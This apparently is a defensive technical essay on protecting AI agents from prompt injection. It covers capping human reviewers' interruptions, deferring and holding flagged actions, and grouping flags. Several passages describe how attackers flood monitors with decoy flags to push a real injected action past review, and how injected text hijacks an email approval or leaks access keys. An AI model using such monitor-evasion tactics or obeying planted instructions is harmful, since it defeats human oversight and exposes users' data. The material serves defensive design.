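Suppose the baseline sends 20 actions a day to a reviewer who behaves as in Turan's model, with a capacity of 25. Without a detector, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the 20. A detector then sends the reviewer 40 more actions that would have run without approval, all of them false alarms. If an attack is the last of the 60 requests, the reviewer stops it with a probability of only 1 − 0.02 × 35, or 0.3. The attack's chance of success, *h₀* in the earlier formula, is now 70% instead of the 0% it was without the detector, although the detector has only added restrictions.

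The detector may still prevent more attacks than it lets through if enough of its flags are correct. But the guarantee was meant to hold no matter how bad the detector is, and an attacker can make almost all of its flags false by planting decoys.

Limiting the reviewer's load restores the guarantee. If the reviewer in this example receives no more than five flags a day on top of the 20 baseline requests, every request still gets full attention. Flags beyond the limit need a response that doesn't use the reviewer's time during live work, such as a block, a narrower permission or a later review. The limit also has to account for baseline requests, because a hijacked agent can generate many of them without raising a flag.

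Reviewers probably can't do a fixed number of extra reviews before their accuracy starts to fall. If their accuracy declines steadily, as the radiologists' did, five extra reviews at 0.12 percentage points each would reduce the chance of catching a later attack by 0.6 points. The operator can then promise only that the detector makes the baseline worse by no more than a small, known amount. To keep the original guarantee, the operator would need separate reviewers for flagged cases who are not taken from the team that handles baseline requests.

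## How deferred review limits live interruptions

If a reviewer has time for only five flags a day, the system can queue the sixth for someone to inspect later, outside the live flow of work. This deferred review lets the operator limit live interruptions without discarding any flags.

Suppose the detector flags the supplier's page just before the agent emails its summary. The system handles the flag in five steps, and the baseline controls apply throughout:

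1. The system records the flag, the action that the agent wants to take and the text that set off the detector.
2. It works out whether it could undo the action and how much harm the action could do.
3. If there is room in the live allowance, which limits how often flags may interrupt people, work stops and the system asks a reviewer now.
4. If the allowance has run out, the case joins a queue. The answers from step 2 determine what happens to the action in the meantime.
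5. A reviewer later takes the case from the queue and releases, refuses or undoes the action.

An operator can also send minor, reversible cases straight to the queue to save the allowance for more serious ones.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines an action as reversible if the system can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot. Changing a local file is usually reversible, but sending an email or deleting a file from a remote store outside the system's control is not. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends classifying risk with fixed rules, because planted text could mislead a language model.

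### A limit that attackers cannot exceed

Network engineers often limit traffic with a token bucket, and the same method works for interruptions. The bucket holds up to *b* tokens and gains new ones at a rate *r*. Each live interruption uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, the system defers the flag. Over a period *T*, the system can use at most the *b* tokens that were in the bucket at the start and the *r*·*T* tokens that arrive, so

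live interruptions ≤ *r*·*T* + *b*

With *r* = 20 a day and *b* = 5, flags can interrupt reviewers at most 25 times in any one day and 105 times in any five days, even if an attacker triggers a million flags.

The limit protects reviewers only if all the agents they oversee share one bucket. If 500 agents each had its own bucket, they could cause 12,500 interruptions a day. Any other way a flag can interrupt a person, such as auto mode's return to manual approval after repeated blocks, must draw from the same bucket.

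Baseline approval requests don't use tokens, because skipping one when the bucket is empty would relax the baseline. The limit therefore covers only the interruptions that flags add, and baseline requests need a separate limit.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured the drawbacks of a hard cap in a different setting, where agents ask users questions to find out what they want. They tested eight language models on customer-service tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. The simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a cap, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. The researchers calculated an attention cost, in which each question counts as one unit, plus up to two more if it is hard to read or unnecessary.

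| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of task score kept | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The task scores understate how much the caps reduced the benefit of asking questions. Agents with no cap scored 49.4 out of 100, but only about 14 of those points came from asking questions, and a cap of one question eliminated half of those 14. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on people's attention by only 16%, which is a reason to enforce a cap in software.

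The study doesn't show how many security flags an operator can safely defer. Its agents asked about things like a shopper's preferred size, and nobody was trying to use up the cap. Once an agent reached the cap, it carried on without an answer. If an agent did that with a flagged action, the action would run under the baseline controls, and a wrong guess could do far more harm than a poor purchase.

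### What happens to an action while it waits

A deferred action can wait in three ways:

| Treatment | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The system holds the action | Delay, which may make the action useless | None from the action until someone releases it |
| The action runs in a sandbox, or with effects that the system can undo | Delay before the effects become final | Some effects may escape the sandbox or prove hard to undo |
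| The action runs under the baseline controls, and a reviewer inspects it afterwards | No delay | An attack is as likely to succeed as it would be without a detector |

Under the tighten-only rule, an operator may let a deferred action fall back to the baseline controls but never below them. For example, an email that normally needs the user's approval still needs it when the review queue is full. Deferring a flag therefore removes at most the protection that the detector added.

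The system should also hold irreversible actions until someone reviews them. The tighten-only rule alone would let them run under the baseline, but a reviewer who finds the attack a day later can't unsend an email. In the running example, the system can hold the email by saving it as a draft. Emergency actions on the protected path described earlier, such as stopping a process the agent started, should not wait.

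Some systems make more actions reversible by delaying their effects. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has the agent work on a copy of local files and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. Before anything becomes final, Cordon checks the whole task at once, which can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single step. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read logs that contain an access key, summarise them and post the summary to a team chat. Each step is routine, but together they leak the key. In tests on 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped all 45 violations before they took effect, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14.

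*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses the waiting time to gather evidence. In the paper's example, a guide on the web tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing to install one would often be a mistake. Kairos lets the agent install the script in a private copy of the project and continue working. When the script runs and tries to send a private key to a stranger, Kairos blocks the transmission and discards the script.

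On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, about the same as the 82.7% it completed with no defence. A stricter version, which refused doubtful actions instead of holding them, completed only 42.7% and was no better at stopping attacks. Holding an action can therefore preserve much more useful work than refusing it.

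But in these tests a language model decided what to do with the held actions. If a person took a day to decide, the agent would finish much less. Hempel and colleagues also leave out attackers who only want to disrupt work. And some actions can't wait, such as a web request whose answer the agent needs before it can continue. Kairos has to decide on such a request before sending it.

Jarmak points out that if an agent keeps working while a case awaits review, a rejection may arrive after other actions have built on the doubtful one, but if everything stops, one case can block unrelated work. Once Kairos holds one action, it also holds the effects of the agent's later actions until the case is settled. This prevents the first problem but allows a single flag to delay the rest of a session.

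Long waits also make careless approvals more dangerous. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a user whose approval of a reply lets the agent send one email with any content. An injected instruction can make the agent use that approval first to send out private data, and the user's reply then fails because the approval is gone. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the injected email can't go out unless it is identical. A reviewer who clears a case from the queue should therefore approve one exact action, and the approval should lapse if the agent changes the recipient or the text.

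### Delayed checks on email

Email providers have used delayed inspection for years. Microsoft offers a service called Safe Attachments, which opens email attachments in an isolated virtual machine to see whether they do anything harmful. A scan usually takes less than 15 minutes. Three of the service's settings closely match the three ways of waiting:

- **Block** holds the message during the scan and quarantines it if the scan finds a threat.
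- **Dynamic Delivery** delivers the text of the message immediately, with a placeholder for each attachment. The recipient can open the attachment once the scan has cleared it, and can preview most PDFs and Office documents safely before then.
- **Monitor** delivers the attachment even if the scan detects a threat, then tracks what happens to it.

Microsoft decided to withdraw Monitor, the riskiest of these. Microsoft's *Monitor action in Safe attachments policy will retire* (2024), as updated in June 2025, scheduled the withdrawal for July and August 2025. Microsoft said it would switch organisations still using Monitor to Block.

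Dynamic Delivery doesn't protect a message forwarded to someone whose mailbox lacks this protection. The attachment arrives there with no scan and no placeholder. A system that lets an agent work with provisional results has to prevent unreviewed content from getting out in a similar way, for instance when the agent copies a held file into a message.

Microsoft also removes some harmful messages after delivery. According to its documentation, zero-hour auto purge (ZAP) searches the last 48 hours of delivered mail for messages that newer information identifies as malicious. It quarantines malware whether or not the user has read the message, but moves ordinary spam only if the message is unread. Microsoft's *ZAP expands cleanup to Deleted Items* describes extending the search to deleted messages. Removing a message doesn't undo what the recipient has already done, such as typing a password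 into a fake login page.

These checks run automatically, so a flood of suspicious attachments uses up computing time more than anyone's attention. A queue that people have to review fills much sooner.

### When a short delay removes the alarm

Some alarms resolve themselves before anyone needs to respond. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow studied how staff responded to alarms from patients' monitors in *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit* (2009). According to Pierson's *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (2009), each patient's room had about six alarms an hour, and only 23% were effective, meaning staff acted within five minutes. The researchers calculated that requiring a change to last 19 seconds before the alarm sounded would eliminate 67% of the ineffective and ignored alarms. If the delay removed no effective alarms, the effective share would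 rise from 23% to about 48%.

This estimate came from observed alarms, not from a trial in which staff worked with delayed ones. A delay could also endanger the few patients who need help within seconds.

The comparison with security flags is limited, because a patient's reading may return to normal while planted text stays on the page. But a delay of a few seconds can reduce interruptions. If ten agents read the same page at about the same time, the system can combine their flags into one question. An agent may also finish the task without the flagged action, which may leave nothing urgent to ask.

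### How a backlog builds up

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, almost all of them harmless. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, the detector raises about 40 false flags a day. Live review covers up to 20 of them, and the other 20 or so go into a queue for deferred review. Reviewers can clear up to 200 deferred cases a day, so they can empty the queue the same day.

An attacker then plants text that raises the number of flags to 600 a day. Once the attacker has used up the burst *b*, 20 flags a day still interrupt someone and 580 go into the queue. Reviewers clear 200 of those a day, so the backlog grows by 380 a day.

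The cap has spared reviewers 580 live interruptions a day, but the attack now delays their reviews. After five days, the backlog is 1,900 cases. If reviewers work through them in order, a new case waits nine and a half days. If the attack then stops, reviewers need about 11 days to catch up, because ordinary flags still add 20 cases a day.

A long backlog can also make reversible actions irreversible. If the system keeps snapshots for 48 hours, the same period that Microsoft's purge covers, reviewers must reach each case within two days to undo the action. If they review 200 cases a day, they can't reach new cases in time once the backlog exceeds 400, which happens early on the second day of the attack.

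Reviewing held actions first can reduce the harm. If 150 of the 580 deferred cases each day involve irreversible actions, reviewers can clear all 150 on the day they arrive and spend the rest of their time on reversible ones. The company then needs to keep snapshots of the reversible actions for longer. If more than 200 held actions arrive each day, some will wait longer and longer.

The operator also needs a rule for held actions that nobody reviews in time. AWS recommends a time limit after which the system tries another reviewer or falls back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. By default, *Parallax* (2026), the design that OpenParallax implements, refuses a request if nobody answers it within 300 seconds. This limit suits live questions, but with a queue that people clear once a day, the system would refuse nearly everything.

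Jarmak considers how many cases reviewers can handle when choosing a detector's threshold. In this example, reviewers can handle 220 flags a day in total, so on days without an attack the company could tolerate a false positive rate of up to 2.2%. At that rate, though, it would have no spare capacity when an attack began.

### Turning many flags into one case

Grouping flags by source can prevent most of this backlog. If all 560 extra flags come from one poisoned document that many agents read, and each of the 40 ordinary flags has a different source, grouping leaves 41 cases instead of 600.

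| | Normal day | Attack, flags reviewed separately | Attack, flags grouped by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 40 | 600 | 600 |
| Cases | 40 | 600 | 41 |
| Reviewed live | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Deferred | 20 | 580 | 21 |
| Cleared from the queue | 20 | 200 | 21 |
| Added to the backlog | 0 | 380 | 0 |

With grouping, the attacker needs flags from more than 180 different sources a day to make the backlog grow. That is difficult if the sources are internal documents, but much easier if anyone can open a new account and post a comment.

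Grouping creates a risk because an attacker can put obvious decoys and a real attack in the same document. A reviewer who closes the case after seeing one harmless result would release the attack too. The reviewer can safely apply a restriction to the whole group, such as quarantining the document, but should release only the actions they have examined. One decision can cover 50 agents that were about to send the same summary to the same colleague, but an email to an unfamiliar address needs its own decision.

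A second automated check can also reduce the number of cases. *ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, uses three levels of review, each more thorough and resource-intensive than the one before. In 300 test runs, the first level processed 8,310 events. The second examined 1,036 of them, and 114, or 1.4% of all events, led to a request for the third. Attackers can make this reduction smaller by writing deliberately ambiguous text, because ambiguous events pass to the higher levels.

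### Filling the allowance before the real attack

An attacker who knows about the live allowance can use it up with decoys, so the system defers the flag on the real attack. With the numbers used here, five decoys empty a full bucket, and about one every 72 minutes keeps it empty.

The attacker's gain depends on whether the deferred action runs before review or is held. If it runs under the baseline controls, the attack's chance of success in the earlier illustration rises from 5% to 30%. If the system holds it, the attack has no effect until a reviewer sees it. Holding irreversible actions therefore removes much of the incentive to fill the allowance, although the attacker may hope that a reviewer with 1,900 cases to clear will approve one too quickly.

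*Parallax* describes a similar attack on its own reviews. Its design limits checks by a language model to 100 a day by default. An attacker can use these up and then submit a harmful action when only fixed rules and a small classifier remain. *Parallax* argues that those two should be safe enough without the language model. But if the language model catches any attacks that the other checks miss, using up its allowance must reduce protection.

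A cap on queued alerts can hide an attack even when nobody plants decoys. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) replayed recorded attacks through intrusion detectors that track how programs, files and network connections interact. In one replay with a limit of ten queued alerts, the system discarded two alerts that matched the labelled attack because earlier alerts had filled the queue. Four of the five trained detectors had agreed on those two alerts, and raising the limit recovered them. In a separate test, a limit of ten kept alerts for both attacks, while a limit of five kept alerts for neither.

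Moon and colleagues present the lost alerts as a counterexample, not as an estimate of how often alerts are lost. The policy they tested discarded excess alerts. A system with deferred review would have kept them, but someone would still have had to find them in the queue.

If reviewers follow a fixed order, such as most harmful first, attackers can choose attacks that rank low. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models this as a game in which attackers learn how an auditor chooses cases and either change their behaviour or give up.

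In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) tested the problem on simulated network attacks. Normal traffic produced about 91,800 false alerts every half hour, and in one set of tests the defender could inspect only 1,000. The simulated attacker knew the defender's policy. The defender lost more by following the fixed priorities built into Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection system, than by dividing inspections evenly among types of alert. A program learned a partly randomised policy that did about 50% better than the even division. Because the false alerts came only from normal traffic, the test doesn't show how well the policy would resist deliberate decoys.

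The operator can also reserve part of the allowance, for example by keeping 5 of the 20 live reviews for payments and deletions of live data. An attacker can then use up those 5 only by getting flags attached to payments or deletions. If the agents that read a planted comment only write summaries, the comment won't do this unless it also persuades an agent to attempt a payment or deletion. But an attacker who can send invoices to a payment agent can use up the reserved reviews directly. Reserving 5 reviews also leaves only 15 for everything else.

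A cap on each source stops one document or account from using the whole allowance. Like the earlier limits on how far a flag can reach, the cap works only if new sources are hard to get. If each source is limited to two live reviews, an attacker needs ten sources to use up the day's 20 live reviews. A strict cap can also delay the discovery of a real attack if the attacker puts two decoys ahead of it in the same document.

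Random sampling makes it harder for attackers to predict which cases reviewers will skip. If reviewers choose 200 of the day's 580 deferred cases at random, each has a 34% chance of review that day, whatever its priority. An attacker can lower that chance to 10% by adding enough decoys to bring the total to 2,000. Sampling therefore works better against repeated attacks than against a single one.

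Random samples also help the operator estimate how many attacks are in the queue, which a sample of only the most suspicious cases can't do. Even so, if the 580 cases included seven attacks, a random sample of 200 would miss all seven about 5% of the time. Jarmak recommends sampling unflagged cases as well, since the queue contains none of the attacks that the detector missed.
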